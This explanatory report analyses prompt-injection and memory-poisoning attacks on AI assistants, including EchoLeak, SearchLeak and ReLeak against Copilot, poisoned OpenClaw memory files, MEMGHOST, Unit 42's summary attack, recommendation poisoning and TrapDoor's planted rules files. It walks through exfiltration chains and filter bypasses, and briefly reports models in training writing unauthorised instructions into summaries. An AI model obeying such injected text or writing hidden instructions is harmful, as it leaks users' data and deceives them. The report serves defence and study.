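The email first had to get past a classifier that Microsoft had trained to recognise injected instructions and block them before they reached Copilot. The researchers worded the email as a request to the employee and never mentioned an assistant. The classifier could work only if hostile instructions looked different from normal correspondence, but office mail also contains many instructions. Ravia adds that good collections of realistic attacks for training such classifiers are scarce. With further training, the classifier might have caught this email, but an attacker could then try another wording.

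Copilot then had to retrieve the email. Ravia assumed for simplicity that Copilot selected material by similarity search, in which case an email on one subject would match only a few questions. The researchers therefore sent one long email with sections on common office subjects such as staff leave, and repeated the payload in each section. Retrieval software usually splits a long text into chunks and gives each its own vector, so the email could match many different questions. They called this "RAG spraying", where RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation.

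Aim's researchers had also considered using copies of a text with small random alterations. In a test on one of OpenAI's embedding models, such alterations could lower a text's cosine similarity with the original to 0.7, less than the similarity between a phrase about greeting cards and one about the philosophy of science. An attacker could in theory spread altered copies across the range of possible questions, but the researchers didn't know which embedding model Copilot used and could not place them. The plain list of subjects was enough to make Copilot retrieve the email for questions on various topics, according to Ravia, who gives no success rate. The system was vulnerable at this stage because it admitted a text on relevance alone, and an outsider can write a text to be relevant.

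Accounts of the attack differ on what the victim had to do. In *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025), Adir Gruss, Aim's chief technology officer, described Copilot as scanning mail in the background. SC Media points out, however, that the victim in Aim's demonstration video asks Copilot about a subject the email mentions, which fits Ravia's description of retrieval. EchoLeak was still zero-click, but the attacker had to wait for the victim to ask Copilot a suitable question.

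Once the email was in the context, its instructions made the model pick out the most sensitive information there and write it into a web address, so the attacker did not need to know which documents existed. Ravia considers this the central step. Copilot's design relied on the model to use private material only for the employee's purposes, and nothing outside the model enforced that. The attacker could steal only what the context contained: the conversation so far, details such as the user's name, and whatever the search had fetched. A question about a planned takeover could therefore expose much more than one about holiday rules.

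The address then had to get past Copilot's link filter, which removed outside links from replies before the employee could click them. Copilot writes its replies in Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text, which allows several ways of writing a link. Microsoft's filter caught the usual form but missed others that the chat window still displayed as links. Removing links after the software had interpreted the Markdown would have been safer, because all the forms look alike by then. The filter also missed some ways of writing images, which a browser loads without a click, as in the ChatGPT leak of 2023.

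The last barrier was Microsoft's content security policy, which limited the domains from which the browser could load images on Copilot's page. The attacker's server was not on the list of allowed domains, but many Microsoft services were. The researchers first found a SharePoint function that would fetch an outside address, but the victim had to accept an invitation to an unfamiliar site. They then found a Teams service, built to fetch link previews, that needed no invitation. The browser sent its request to Teams, as the policy allowed. The policy did not restrict requests made by Teams, which passed this one on to the attacker's server with the stolen data in the address.

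The employee would have had little chance of noticing. Copilot normally names the sources of an answer, but the instructions in the email made it leave the email out of those sources.

Several changes would have broken this particular chain. The smallest was to restrict the Teams service, but that would have left the SharePoint route and the clickable link. A complete link filter would have blocked both links and images, which would have been enough if no other form of output could carry data. Keeping outsiders' mail out of any context that held internal data, including earlier messages in the conversation as well as retrieved files, would have worked regardless of how data could leave, because there would have been nothing confidential to take. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, a short post on Aim's report, Willison (2025) counted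 the attack as another case of his lethal trifecta, which includes private data and untrusted text. Keeping those two apart would also make Copilot less useful, since much office work consists of answering outsiders with the help of internal files.

### Five months to a fix

Aim's researchers spent about three months working out how Copilot operated before they reported the flaw in January 2025. Gruss told Goldman that Microsoft attempted a fix in April and found further problems in May. He called the five months "on the (very) high side" and said the delay was partly because the flaw was new, so it took time to involve the right Microsoft teams and explain the problem to them. Aim withheld its findings until the fix was complete. Reddy and Gujral date the final fix to May and publication to 11 June.

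Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. A spokesperson told Goldman that the company had fixed it before it affected any customers, and Microsoft stated in its disclosure that nobody had exploited it. Aim also knew of no victims. Microsoft was best placed to check, since Copilot and Teams both ran on its systems, but the spokesperson's statement did not describe how it had checked.

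The statement also did not explain the fix. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft began removing embedded images and the overlooked kind of link from incoming external content, and reportedly added options to restrict Copilot's use of external communications. To Ravia's knowledge, no setting available to a company's administrators could have prevented the attack before these changes.

### SearchLeak: one click on a Microsoft address

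A year later, researchers at the security company Varonis reached the same kind of data without sending an email for Copilot to retrieve. *SearchLeak* (2026) describes their attack on Copilot Enterprise Search, the part of the product that finds a company's messages, meetings and files. A link to the search page could include a query, which Copilot ran when the page opened. Copilot treated the query as instructions as well as search terms, so an attacker could put instructions in a link and send it to an employee by any channel. The link led to a genuine Microsoft site, so filters that look for suspicious domains were unlikely to block it.

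After the click, Copilot searched the employee's mailbox and put what it found into an image address. Microsoft had a safeguard that turned image markup into plain text, but only once the reply was complete. The browser displayed the reply as Copilot produced it and requested the image as soon as it appeared. This is a race condition, a flaw in which the outcome depends on which of two operations happens first. The image request went to Bing, Microsoft's search engine, and Bing's servers then fetched the attacker's address through the search-by-image feature.

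The attack used Bing to fetch an outside address, as EchoLeak had used the Teams service. Bing's domain was already on the list of permitted image sources that Ravia had published a year earlier. Both the race condition and the misuse of a server to fetch outside addresses are old types of web flaw. Varonis found that the attack needed all three weaknesses. The link put the attacker's instructions into Copilot, the race condition let the image request out, and Bing got the request past the content security policy.

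| | EchoLeak (2025) | SearchLeak (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | An email that Copilot retrieves | A link with instructions in its address |
| User action | An ordinary question to Copilot | One click |
| Reach | Data in the context at the time | Data that a search on the victim's account can find |
| Way out | Teams link previews | Bing search by image |
| Repair | On Microsoft's servers, five months after the report | On Microsoft's servers, by 4 June 2026 |
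| Severity score | 9.3 | 6.5 or 7.5 |

The click makes SearchLeak harder to carry out, which helps explain its lower scores. Microsoft scored it 6.5 and the US National Vulnerability Database 7.5, as The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) noted, although Microsoft still rated it critical. EchoLeak depended on whatever the employee's question had brought into the context, whereas a SearchLeak attacker could choose what to search for and when, for example a security code that had just arrived by email. The example Varonis published extracts the title of one email. Varonis' longer list of possible losses, which includes salary data and acquisition plans, is based on what Copilot could search.

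The different entry points also need different defences. In EchoLeak, the software could in principle have labelled the email as outside text. In SearchLeak, the attacker's words arrived as the user's own query, so a model could have followed them even if it handled every label correctly. Tenable had found a similar link in ChatGPT. Varonis had already used the method against the consumer version of Copilot, in an attack it called Reprompt, and was surprised that it also worked on the enterprise product. A simple remedy is for the software to put the query in the search box and wait for the user to submit it.

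Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), the advisory on SearchLeak, lists the flaw as fully mitigated and not exploited, with no action required from customers. Varonis advises developers to sanitize replies as the browser displays them and to review every permitted domain that fetches user-supplied URLs.

After these repairs, on 3 December 2026, Simonovich (2026) announced in *ReLeak* three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot from Cato AI Labs, formerly Aim's research department. As in EchoLeak, an unread email waits in the inbox until an ordinary request causes Copilot to retrieve it. Data then leaves through an image address, a link to a saved file, or code that Copilot runs, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026). The last route worked even though Microsoft's documentation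 said that the sandbox, the closed environment for running such code, blocked outbound traffic. The image route went through Bing, according to Nexo Causal's *ReLeak* (2026), so Bing again provided a way past the restrictions.

Microsoft patched the three routes on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November, and Cato knew of no affected customers. Cato's researchers concluded that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*). Cato sells protection against such attacks, but the record supports its researchers' conclusion, because Microsoft blocked each reported route out while an outsider's email could still enter the same context as internal data.

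### Why file permissions did not help

The protections that restrict users to their own files worked as designed in EchoLeak but did not apply to the problem. This is a more accurate description than Goldman's, which was that EchoLeak bypassed them. Suppose a payroll manager asks Copilot about a pay review. The software confirms that she may open the salary file and adds it to the context. If a stranger's email is also there, its instructions can determine what the model does with the salaries. The permission check has already finished by then, and it covered only the manager's right to read the file, not whose instructions would shape the reply or who would receive the data.

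Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy, meaning that it has legitimate authority and someone without that authority gets it to act on their behalf. Ravia similarly compares it to Unix programs that run with more privileges than the person who starts them. Programmers keep such programs safe by limiting them to a few fixed operations. Copilot is much harder to limit because it is meant to carry out any request an employee can put into words. Varonis observes that in SearchLeak the attacker effectively inherited the victim's access without logging in.

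Stricter permissions still reduce the damage. If an employee loses access to thousands of files unrelated to the job, so does anyone who misuses that employee's Copilot. But the most valuable victims are people whose work requires confidential data, such as the payroll manager, who needs the salary file. No permission setting can keep that data from Copilot and still let them use Copilot to work on it.

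A check suited to this problem would have to consider everyone whose text influenced the reply. If the context included a stranger's email, the software could treat the reply as possibly under the stranger's control and block it from triggering any request to an outside server. To do this, the software needs a record of where each piece of text came from, which some newer designs keep.

### How good are the proposed defences?

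Reddy and Gujral propose defences at every stage of EchoLeak, from filters on incoming mail to limits on what the browser may load. They worked from published accounts and did not reproduce the attack or test any defence. A table in their paper uses ticks to show which of eight measures address which of six parts of the attack. The ticks should be read as predictions because the table is captioned as theoretical, although one sentence in the paper describes them as results "in our tests".

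Their first proposal is to wrap outside text in tags and instruct the model never to follow commands between them. They write that such a hard separation could have blocked EchoLeak. But given Ye and colleagues' results on role markers, tags are unlikely to provide a hard separation, especially against an email that imitated the style of a normal request. The proposed lists of known attack phrases are also weak, because the email got past Microsoft's classifier by containing no such phrases. These measures would probably stop careless attackers, but a company could not rely on them to protect its salary files.

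The proposal to separate sources during retrieval is much stronger. Copilot would answer from internal material by default and include outside mail only when the user asked for it. Reddy and Gujral say that EchoLeak "fails by design" if mail from unknown senders never contributes to answers about internal projects. Yet in their table they predict that this measure would fail against zero-click theft. Their text is more convincing, at least for questions that don't call for outside mail. The table may reflect cases in which an employee asks about a supplier's message and an internal contract together. Such cases are common, so Copilot would also need a second defence.

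For that second layer, they recommend a strict content security policy that permits only the company's own domains. This would stop a direct request to an unknown server, but EchoLeak and SearchLeak both sent data out through Microsoft's own services. They also recommend hardening any service that fetches addresses for others, mainly by blocking private network addresses and long chains of redirects. These steps protect a company's internal machines from outside requests, but they would not stop the service from fetching an ordinary public website owned by the attacker. Varonis' advice to look for permitted domains that fetch arbitrary addresses comes closer to the actual fault.

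A signed media proxy, also listed in the table, would deal with that fault more directly. It would load an image only if the image's address carried a valid, unexpired signature from the company's own software. An address composed by the model would have no signature, as long as the software did not sign every address that appeared in a reply. The proxy covers only images, and two of the three ReLeak routes did not use them.

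Reddy and Gujral would also have Copilot ask the user before it contacts an outside site. They predict that human review would stop the zero-click theft, and it would at least alert the user to a request that EchoLeak made silently. To be useful, the prompt would have to show the final destination and the data about to leave. In EchoLeak the browser's request went to a Teams address, so an employee who saw only the first destination would have thought they were approving a connection to Microsoft.

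## Personal agents that keep their memory in files and summaries

Microsoft 365 Copilot had to retrieve the attacker's email again for each new attack. A personal agent can copy text from such an email into its own notes and load those notes into every later session, even if the email is gone. The process is easy to follow in OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's machine, because it stores its memories in text files that the user can open.

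### Notes, preferences and orders

According to OpenClaw's *Memory overview*, the model remembers only what the agent saves to disk as Markdown files in a folder called the workspace. MEMORY.md holds lasting facts and decisions, USER.md holds the user's preferences, and dated files hold daily notes. The workspace also contains AGENTS.md, the agent's operating instructions, and SOUL.md, which sets its personality and limits. OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* lists AGENTS.md, SOUL.md and USER.md as files that load in every session, while MEMORY.md loads only in private ones. The agent has to search for older daily notes.

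These files have different purposes, but they all become text in the same context, and their wording doesn't distinguish those purposes. OpenClaw's agent writes preferences in USER.md as commands. *Memory architecture*, an earlier OpenClaw design document, justifies this with research in which models stopped applying a preference after a few turns if it was only present in the context, and followed it better when it was restated as a directive near the request. In the workshop example, USER.md would therefore contain a command to sort invoices by customer name, with no record that the owner asked for it. Writing preferences as commands makes the agent more dependable, but a preference planted by a supplier's document would also become a command.

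Notes can also become operating instructions. OpenClaw's default template lets the agent edit MEMORY.md freely in private chats and tells it to record lessons in AGENTS.md or in the relevant skill, a file of instructions for a particular task. A lesson drawn from a misleading web page could end up among the rules the agent reads first.

ChatGPT saved memories through a dedicated tool, so OpenAI could block that tool in risky situations. An OpenClaw agent can change its memory with the same general tools it uses to edit a letter or a spreadsheet. An agent allowed to edit files can therefore also change its own future behaviour, and blocking file edits would stop much of its useful work. *Memory architecture* states that any process able to edit the memory files "already controls the agent workspace". The agent's tools can also reach the rest of the computer unless the user turns on a sandbox.

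MITRE (2026), a US non-profit that catalogues attack techniques, described how an attacker could use this. A simple indirect prompt injection gets the agent to run a script, which plants instructions in the agent's future system prompts. The attacker can then send new commands from a remote server, as in Rehberger's later attack on ChatGPT.

Plain files have the advantage that users can read every line in a text editor and delete what looks wrong. But users have to think to check, and an attacker can try to avoid raising suspicion.

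### One email, with no second attempt

Other researchers have tested poisoned memories in a simulated OpenClaw setting. In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran the real program with a working mail server. The attacker could send one email but could not query the agent or see how it reacted. They counted an attack as a full success only if the agent stored the false memory, did not reveal this in its reply, and behaved differently in a later session because of the memory.

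Their benchmark, WhisperBench, has 108 cases. Each includes an inbox with one hostile email among harmless ones, a false fact or preference for that email to plant, and an ordinary question to ask in a later session. The possible harms include bad health advice, financial loss and weakened security.

The researchers trained a small language model, which they called MEMGHOST, to write the hostile emails. It practised on a simplified copy of a personal agent, while another model scored what the copy stored and what it told the user. An email earned full credit for getting the memory into a file that loads in every session, but only a fifth as much for getting it into notes that the agent would have to search. MEMGHOST learned first from successful examples and then by reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely. After training on 52 of the cases, it wrote one email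 for each of the other 56, with these results:

| Model running the agent | Stored the memory, background | Full success, background | Full success, foreground |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 96.4% | 87.5% | 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2% | 71.4% | 48.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92.9% | 80.4% | 71.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 94.6% | 78.6% | 21.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 96.4% | 91.1% | 76.8% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 96.4% | 75.0% | 42.9% |

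The two Claude models ran in an agent built with Anthropic's Claude Code SDK, and the others ran in OpenClaw. In the foreground tests, the user asked the agent to check the mail. In the background tests, the agent checked it on a schedule. OpenClaw calls each scheduled check a heartbeat. If the agent finds nothing urgent during a heartbeat, it gives a short acknowledgement, which OpenClaw discards, so the user normally sees nothing. This avoids pointless notifications, but it also means the user normally doesn't see when a false memory enters the files.

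MiniMax-M2.5 had a low foreground score because its replies often included its reasoning, which revealed the attack. It still stored the false memory in 98.2% of cases. Zhang and colleagues point out that agents trained to work quietly conceal such an attack better.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted all seven older attack methods that the researchers tried, including one that revised each email up to 50 times on the practice agent, but MEMGHOST's emails succeeded against it in 71.4% of background cases. Its resistance to known attacks was therefore a poor guide to how it would handle a new one, as Ye and colleagues had warned.

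The success rates are probably higher than an attacker would get with arbitrary false memories, because the benchmark includes only memories that had already worked in a test. The researchers put the false memory from each of 200 candidate cases directly into OpenClaw's files, with GPT-5.4 as the model, and kept the 108 cases in which it changed the agent's behaviour as intended. Every hostile email also started in the inbox, so the rates do not account for spam filters.

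The weakness extends beyond text files. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the files with Mem0, which keeps memories in a searchable vector database, MEMGHOST still fully succeeded in 85.7% of background cases on GPT-5.4. It also succeeded in 80.4% on NanoClaw and 82.1% on Hermes, two other personal agents, with their usual memory.

### What the defences caught

In the MEMGHOST paper, Zhang and colleagues report that Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to ignore outside instructions, still stored the false memory in 49.07% of cases, which confirms the 49% given in press reports. They do not report how often the stored memories later affected the model's behaviour. They also give no rate for the same model without the protective training, so the figure doesn't show how much the training helped. It corresponds to 53 of the 108 cases, but to no whole number out of the 56 on which MEMGHOST had not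 trained. The test therefore probably included some of its training cases, which would favour the attacker.

The two monitoring tools did worse on OpenClaw. DataSentinel, which inspects incoming text for injected instructions, missed 91.59% of the attacks. AgentDoG, which reviews the full record of an agent's actions, missed 93.46% on OpenClaw but only 40.38% on the Claude Code SDK agent.

Zhang and colleagues also tried having the user ask the agent to report what it had checked and done. On OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, full success fell from 75.0% to 1.8%. The agent still stored the false memory in 67.9% of cases, but its reply usually revealed this, so a user who reads the reply can delete the entry. The researchers tested this precaution only in the foreground, where a user is present to ask for the report.

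### Stored, loaded and acted on

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?*, studied the same kind of attack, which they call cross-session stored prompt injection. They compare it to stored cross-site scripting, in which an attacker saves hostile code on a website, for example in a comment, and it runs in later visitors' browsers. They built 486 test cases around online shopping, travel and finance, and ran them on five models in an agent similar to OpenClaw. After the first session, they discarded the conversation, kept only what the agent had saved, and started a new session with a harmless request.

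On average, 41.9% of the attempts succeeded. The agents stored the hostile content in 77.4% of attempts, later loaded 86.3% of what they had stored, and acted on 64.6% of what they had loaded. These figures are averages across models and settings, so their product doesn't exactly match the overall success rate. Attacks on different models could succeed at similar rates for different reasons. In the shopping tests, GLM-5.1 stored only 37.0% of the attacks but acted on every one it later loaded, while Llama-3.1-8B stored 96.3% and acted on 39.6% of those it loaded. Stricter checks on what enters memory would therefore help Llama-3.1-8B much more than GLM-5.1, which already kept most of the attacks out of its memory.

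Content in files that the agent always loaded reached the later session every time, while content that it had to search for got there about half the time. Most of the failures happened because the agent never searched. Always-loaded files such as OpenClaw's AGENTS.md are therefore the best place for an attacker to plant a line, and MEMGHOST's training rewarded it for reaching them.

Attacks that planted false facts succeeded 73.6% of the time, those that tried to change the agent's actions 35.5%, and those that planted preferences only 6.8%. Xie and colleagues explain that an agent readily accepts a fact as background knowledge, but a planted preference has to override the criteria the agent already uses to choose. If a user asks for the cheapest flight, a stored preference for one airline may not change the agent's choice, but a false price could, even though the agent still applies the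 user's criterion.

Even when an attack changes what the agent does, the result can look like good work. In an example from *MemHarmBench* (2026), an imported note makes an agent save a default rule about expense summaries. When the user asks for a routine summary in a later session, the agent writes one that names Harbor Clearing as the recipient instead of Northstar Travel.

Xie and colleagues also tested four widely used filters for hostile prompts. The filters detected between 0% and 14.8% of the attacks in the first session, and between 0.4% and 36.2% in the second, when the stored text came back. These results aren't directly comparable with the MEMGHOST figures, because Xie and colleagues describe the agent as receiving a hostile request, which is easier to arrange in a test than hiding one in somebody's inbox.

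### Summaries as a second way in

An agent can also retain text from an outside source without deliberately saving it. When a conversation gets too long for the context window, many agents replace the older part with a summary. Some also write a summary at the end of each session and load it into the next. The model that writes the summary reads the whole conversation, including any web pages the agent retrieved, so text from those pages can end up in the summary.

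In 2025, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated an attack through such summaries. The team used Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for building agents, to create a travel assistant that could book trips and read websites. With memory switched on, the service summarises each session and can keep the summaries for up to a year.

The victim gave the assistant a link supplied by the attacker. The page contained hidden text meant to affect the later summary rather than the current conversation, so the assistant answered normally. When the session ended, the software sent the whole conversation, including the page as a tool result, to a model to be summarised. The hidden text imitated the markers that separated the conversation from the summarising instructions. The model treated part of the page as instructions and copied the attacker's orders into the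 summary under an invented heading. Amazon's default instructions, which require the summary to include every detail, may have helped the attack.

Several days later, the victim returned to book another trip. The software placed the summary among the assistant's system instructions. The assistant then made the booking and silently sent the booking details to the attacker inside a web address.

The attacker's text arrived as tool output in the first session but was system text in the second, so a model that followed role labels perfectly would have had more reason to obey it the second time. A safer design would keep summaries out of the system instructions, or at least mark which parts came from outside sources.

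Amazon told Unit 42 that such attacks are easy to mitigate with its existing protections, in particular a guardrail that detects prompt attacks. Unit 42 had left the guardrail off and agrees that it stops this attack. The demonstration shows what a minimally protected agent can do. Unit 42 gives no success rate. Another recommended protection, checking whether the user's input is safe, seems less suited to the problem, because the user only asked the agent to read a link.

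OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 that models in training had written unauthorised instructions into such summaries, so the source need not be an outsider.

### Quarantine in OpenClaw

Palo Alto Networks criticised OpenClaw in *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* for having no enforceable boundary between outside content and the agent's powerful tools. OpenClaw's developers have since started to track where memories come from. The first version, described in *Memory architecture*, labelled text by who had sent the message, so if the owner asked for a summary of a web page, the summary was still labelled as coming from the owner's turn.

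The release notes for OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1*, a version released after the MEMGHOST paper, list a stricter rule. Once a tool returns content from the network, OpenClaw treats anything the agent writes to memory in the rest of that turn as untrusted. OpenClaw's *Memory provenance and deletion* explains that such a write to MEMORY.md or USER.md marks the whole file as untrusted, and the software stops loading it automatically. The rule applies even if the text looks harmless, which is an advantage over the filters that MEMGHOST evaded.

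The rule is also blunt, because one tainted line removes every genuine memory in the file from automatic use, and later tracked writes don't restore the file's status. A user who corrects MEMORY.md in a text editor can trigger the quarantine too, because the file no longer matches the recorded version when the agent next edits it. As with ChatGPT's rule on connectors, users may be tempted to work around this one.

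The protection also has gaps. Files that predate the tracking keep their old status, and the agent can still find untrusted notes by searching. OpenClaw's documentation describes the quarantine only for MEMORY.md and USER.md. However, AGENTS.md also loads in every session, and the default template directs the agent to write lessons there. OpenClaw's *Provenance* acknowledges that tools with the necessary access can still write to files directly, and it does not claim immunity to every poisoning attack.

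OpenClaw applies the same labels when it condenses daily notes into long-term memory, a background process called dreaming. The software drops untrusted notes before the model sees them, so a web page's text cannot become more trusted by being summarised, as it did in Unit 42's demonstration. Notes that the agent derived from the owner's conversations can still enter long-term memory. An unauthorised instruction that the model produced itself, in a turn with no outside content, could presumably enter it too.

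## Memory poisoning in use: planted recommendations and malicious software packages

Researchers staged all the attacks described so far, but in 2026 two security teams found people outside research trying something similar for profit. In February, Microsoft (2026) reported in *Manipulating AI memory for profit* that ordinary businesses were trying to make assistants remember and favour them, a practice it named AI recommendation poisoning. In May, the security company Socket found TrapDoor, a campaign of malicious software packages that left hidden instructions for programmers' assistants. There is good evidence that the businesses and the people behind TrapDoor tried to influence assistants, but much less that they succeeded.

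### A link with the request already filled in

Most major assistants let a web link open them with a request already typed in the input box. The businesses Microsoft found put such links behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". The text contained a request to summarize the page, along with a request to remember the company as a trusted source or to cite it in future conversations. Some of the links also arrived by email.

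As in SearchLeak, the planted text arrives as the user's own question rather than in an outside document. Microsoft lists "content separation", which distinguishes user instructions from external content, among its safeguards for Copilot, but this would help little here if the software treats the filled-in text as the user's. A filter for known wordings, also on Microsoft's list, is more likely to work against companies that all copy one template.

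It is less clear how much chance the user has to intervene. Microsoft says the text fills the input box, but also that it executes automatically after the click. Search Engine Land's *AI buttons*, a partial defence of the practice by the search consultant Casey Markee, says the user can edit or ignore the request before running it. Assistants may differ on this. Even if the assistant waits, a user who clicked the button to save time may well submit the text without reading it.

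### Attempts, stored memories and changed advice

Microsoft's researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days. They found 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance, health and legal services. All 31 were real businesses, and one sold security products. In the most aggressive prompts, companies tried to put a full advertisement, with product features and selling points, into the assistant's memory.

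These figures show that companies made the attempts, but they count different wordings, not how many people received or clicked the links. They also leave out any link that was behind a web page button but was never emailed. Microsoft published a search that its customers can use to find these attempts by looking for links with words like "remember" and "trusted". If its own researchers collected their examples in a similar way, they would have missed companies that phrased the request differently.

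The evidence that assistants stored the content comes from a demonstration in which Microsoft's researchers made a button for a fictional website, clicked it, and found the site listed as a trusted source in the assistant's saved memories. At least one popular assistant could therefore be influenced this way at the time. Microsoft does not say how many real users were affected. It also says that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in multiple cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported.

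Microsoft observed attempts at memory poisoning but offers no evidence that they changed later advice. Its report opens with a fictional example in which a finance chief commits millions to a cloud provider because of a planted memory, although the report then states, "This isn't a thought experiment". A planted memory may have no effect, or an unintended one. In the laboratory study *The Injection Paradox* (2026), planted recommendations led safety-trained models to suppress the brand that the recommendations were meant to promote.

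Some later accounts do not keep these distinctions. One is the OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's AI incident monitor. It refers to "over 50 companies", apparently mistaking the number of prompts for the number of companies, and says the attempts led to biased recommendations.

### Why a user may not notice

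A biased recommendation is harder to notice than a stolen password, which eventually causes visible trouble, because it can look like a good answer. If the workshop's owner asks for invoicing software and the assistant suggests a decent product, nothing in the reply shows that it would have suggested a different one without the planted line. Asking again may not help, because assistants' recommendations vary anyway. Search Engine Journal's *Microsoft*, a trade report on the findings, mentions research in which the brands that AI systems recommended varied across nearly every query. To detect a bias, someone would have to ask the same question many times with the memory and many times without it. The user may also have forgotten the click by the time it affects an answer.

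Skepticism about AI may protect users less than they expect. Participants in *First Impressions* (2026) said they trusted user reviews more than AI summaries, yet the summaries were the more influential source about twice as often as participants said they were. The study did not involve planted memories, but it suggests that general warnings to distrust AI could fail, since these participants were already distrustful and still underestimated the summaries' influence.

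Microsoft advises users to ask the assistant why it recommends something and to request references, which would expose an unsupported recommendation. But many of the planted prompts contain instructions to cite the website of the company that planted them, so the reference may come from the same source as the bias. In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026), participants were often wary of paid placement, but on factual matters they implicitly trusted citations regardless of which website was cited.

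Microsoft's other advice, to review saved memories and delete unfamiliar ones, is better, but the list users see may be incomplete. OpenAI describes ChatGPT's memory summary as a high-level view that does not necessarily include every detail the assistant can use. Planted memories can also be hard to spot, because a line that calls a recipe site a good source on baking looks much like something the user might have said.

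### Search optimisation and memory poisoning

The companies could use a method that a marketer had published openly in June 2025 as a response to falling traffic from Google. In *Why "AI Share Buttons" Might Be the Smartest Growth Hack*, Yesilyurt (2025) called it "SEO for AI memory". SEO, or search engine optimisation, means getting pages to rank higher in search results. He suggested that shops run a campaign before Black Friday so that customers' assistants would already remember the brand when customers asked what to buy. He also offered a free link generator and a website plugin, and remarked that nobody was using such buttons yet. Eight months later, Microsoft traced the prompts it had found to public tools of this kind, including a package that shares its name with Yesilyurt's method, CiteMET.

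Yesilyurt's evidence that the method worked was screenshots of traffic from assistants and of a ChatGPT response. Markee gives fuller figures for one food blog, Leite's Culinaria, which began adding AI buttons and short on-page summaries in June 2025. Visits from ChatGPT rose from 232 to 1,835 between one November-to-March period and the next. The buttons may have contributed little to this rise, because the blog had also changed its pages and there was no comparison group. Readers used the buttons mostly for help with cooking. Of the 9,332 clicks on the four most popular functions, 745 (8%) were for a summary. Markee finds no evidence that the buttons make assistants cite a site more often at scale.

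The security writer Bruce Schneier classes the practice with search optimisation and expects it to become "big business" (*Manipulating AI Summarization Features*, 2026). Microsoft also compares it to adware, because it stays with the user and keeps promoting a brand without clear consent. Markee considers hidden text that tries to override an assistant's instructions deceptive, but he likens a visible, pre-filled request to a bookmark. One of his examples of good practice asks the assistant to summarise a recipe and to associate the site with expertise in that kind of cooking for future reference, which Microsoft would probably count as poisoning.

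A better test is whether the user meant to store the claim. Someone who clicks a button labelled "Remember this site" knows roughly what will happen, but someone who clicks "Summarize" has asked only for a summary, even if the rest of the request appears in a box afterwards. The comparison with a bookmark is also weak, because the planted line contains the site's own assessment of itself, which the assistant may later treat as the user's opinion, while a bookmark saves only an address and leaves the user to judge the page.

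Search optimisation, even when aggressive, works through material that the assistant finds while looking for an answer, when it can compare a company's claims with other sites. A planted memory can influence the answer before any such comparison. By this standard, Yesilyurt's follow-up post, *CiteMET Method Part 2* (2025), also goes further than ordinary optimisation. He recommends ending articles with instructions for AI systems on when to cite the site, which he calls structured data rather than spam. An assistant that obeyed them would be following an indirect prompt injection. He also tested a page of instructions addressed to language models and reported that it did not work on ChatGPT.

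Markee is right that a personal memory affects one user, while a manipulated search ranking affects everyone who searches. But rivals and the search company can inspect a public ranking, but not what a stranger's assistant has stored. Google's spam policies reflect this difference. According to PPC Land (2026), they cover attempts to manipulate AI responses in Google Search, which the company made explicit on 15 May 2026 without adding new rules. Sites that break the policies may rank lower or disappear from the results. The policies do not mention an assistant's stored memory.

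### TrapDoor: instructions left in project files

TrapDoor was a plainly criminal campaign that used malicious software packages. Programmers build much of their software from packages, which are pieces of code that others publish in public collections such as npm, PyPI and Crates.io. Socket tracked more than 34 malicious packages, in over 384 versions, across these three collections. The Hacker News (2026) reported that they were designed to steal passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and cloud service keys from developers working on cryptocurrency and AI. Socket recorded the first activity on 22 May 2026, while Phoenix Security's *TrapDoor Supply Chain Campaign* dates the start to 19 May.

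Several of the npm packages contained the same program, which searched the computer for credentials and tested whether they worked. Phoenix Security found that this program also planted .cursorrules and CLAUDE.md files. The programming assistants Cursor and Claude Code read standing instructions for a project from these files, much as OpenClaw reads AGENTS.md. The planted files contained instructions written in characters that are invisible on screen.

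TrapDoor therefore tampered with stored instructions, not with memories that an assistant had saved. It didn't have to get a model to save anything, because a program running on the developer's computer can usually change project files directly. A defence that checks what the assistant saves would not detect the change. The tampered instructions would work only if an assistant later read the file and followed them, and Expert Insights' *TrapDoor Crypto Stealer Targets AI Developers in Coordinated Campaign* (2026) repeats Socket's caution that this part may not work reliably across models and tools.

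Socket did not establish that an assistant helped in any theft, and the thieves did not need one because their own program could already search for the credentials. The OECD's *TrapDoor Malware Exploits AI Coding Assistants to Steal Crypto and Credentials* (2026), another AI-generated entry, overstates the evidence when it describes the exploitation of Claude and Cursor as "enabling theft".

The planted files could still be useful to an attacker after the developer removed the malicious package, because removing a package does not normally delete files it has written elsewhere. If the developer then shared the project, colleagues' assistants might also read the planted instructions.

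### How often it happens

Nobody has published a rate for either practice. Calculating one for planted recommendations would require knowing how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the line, and how many later answers changed. The companies that run mail services and assistants hold most of these records, and often no single company has all of them. When an employee clicks a link in Outlook that opens ChatGPT, Microsoft may have a record of the click, but OpenAI has the saved memory. Microsoft's report includes a search that some customers can use to identify employees who clicked such links, but the report gives no totals.

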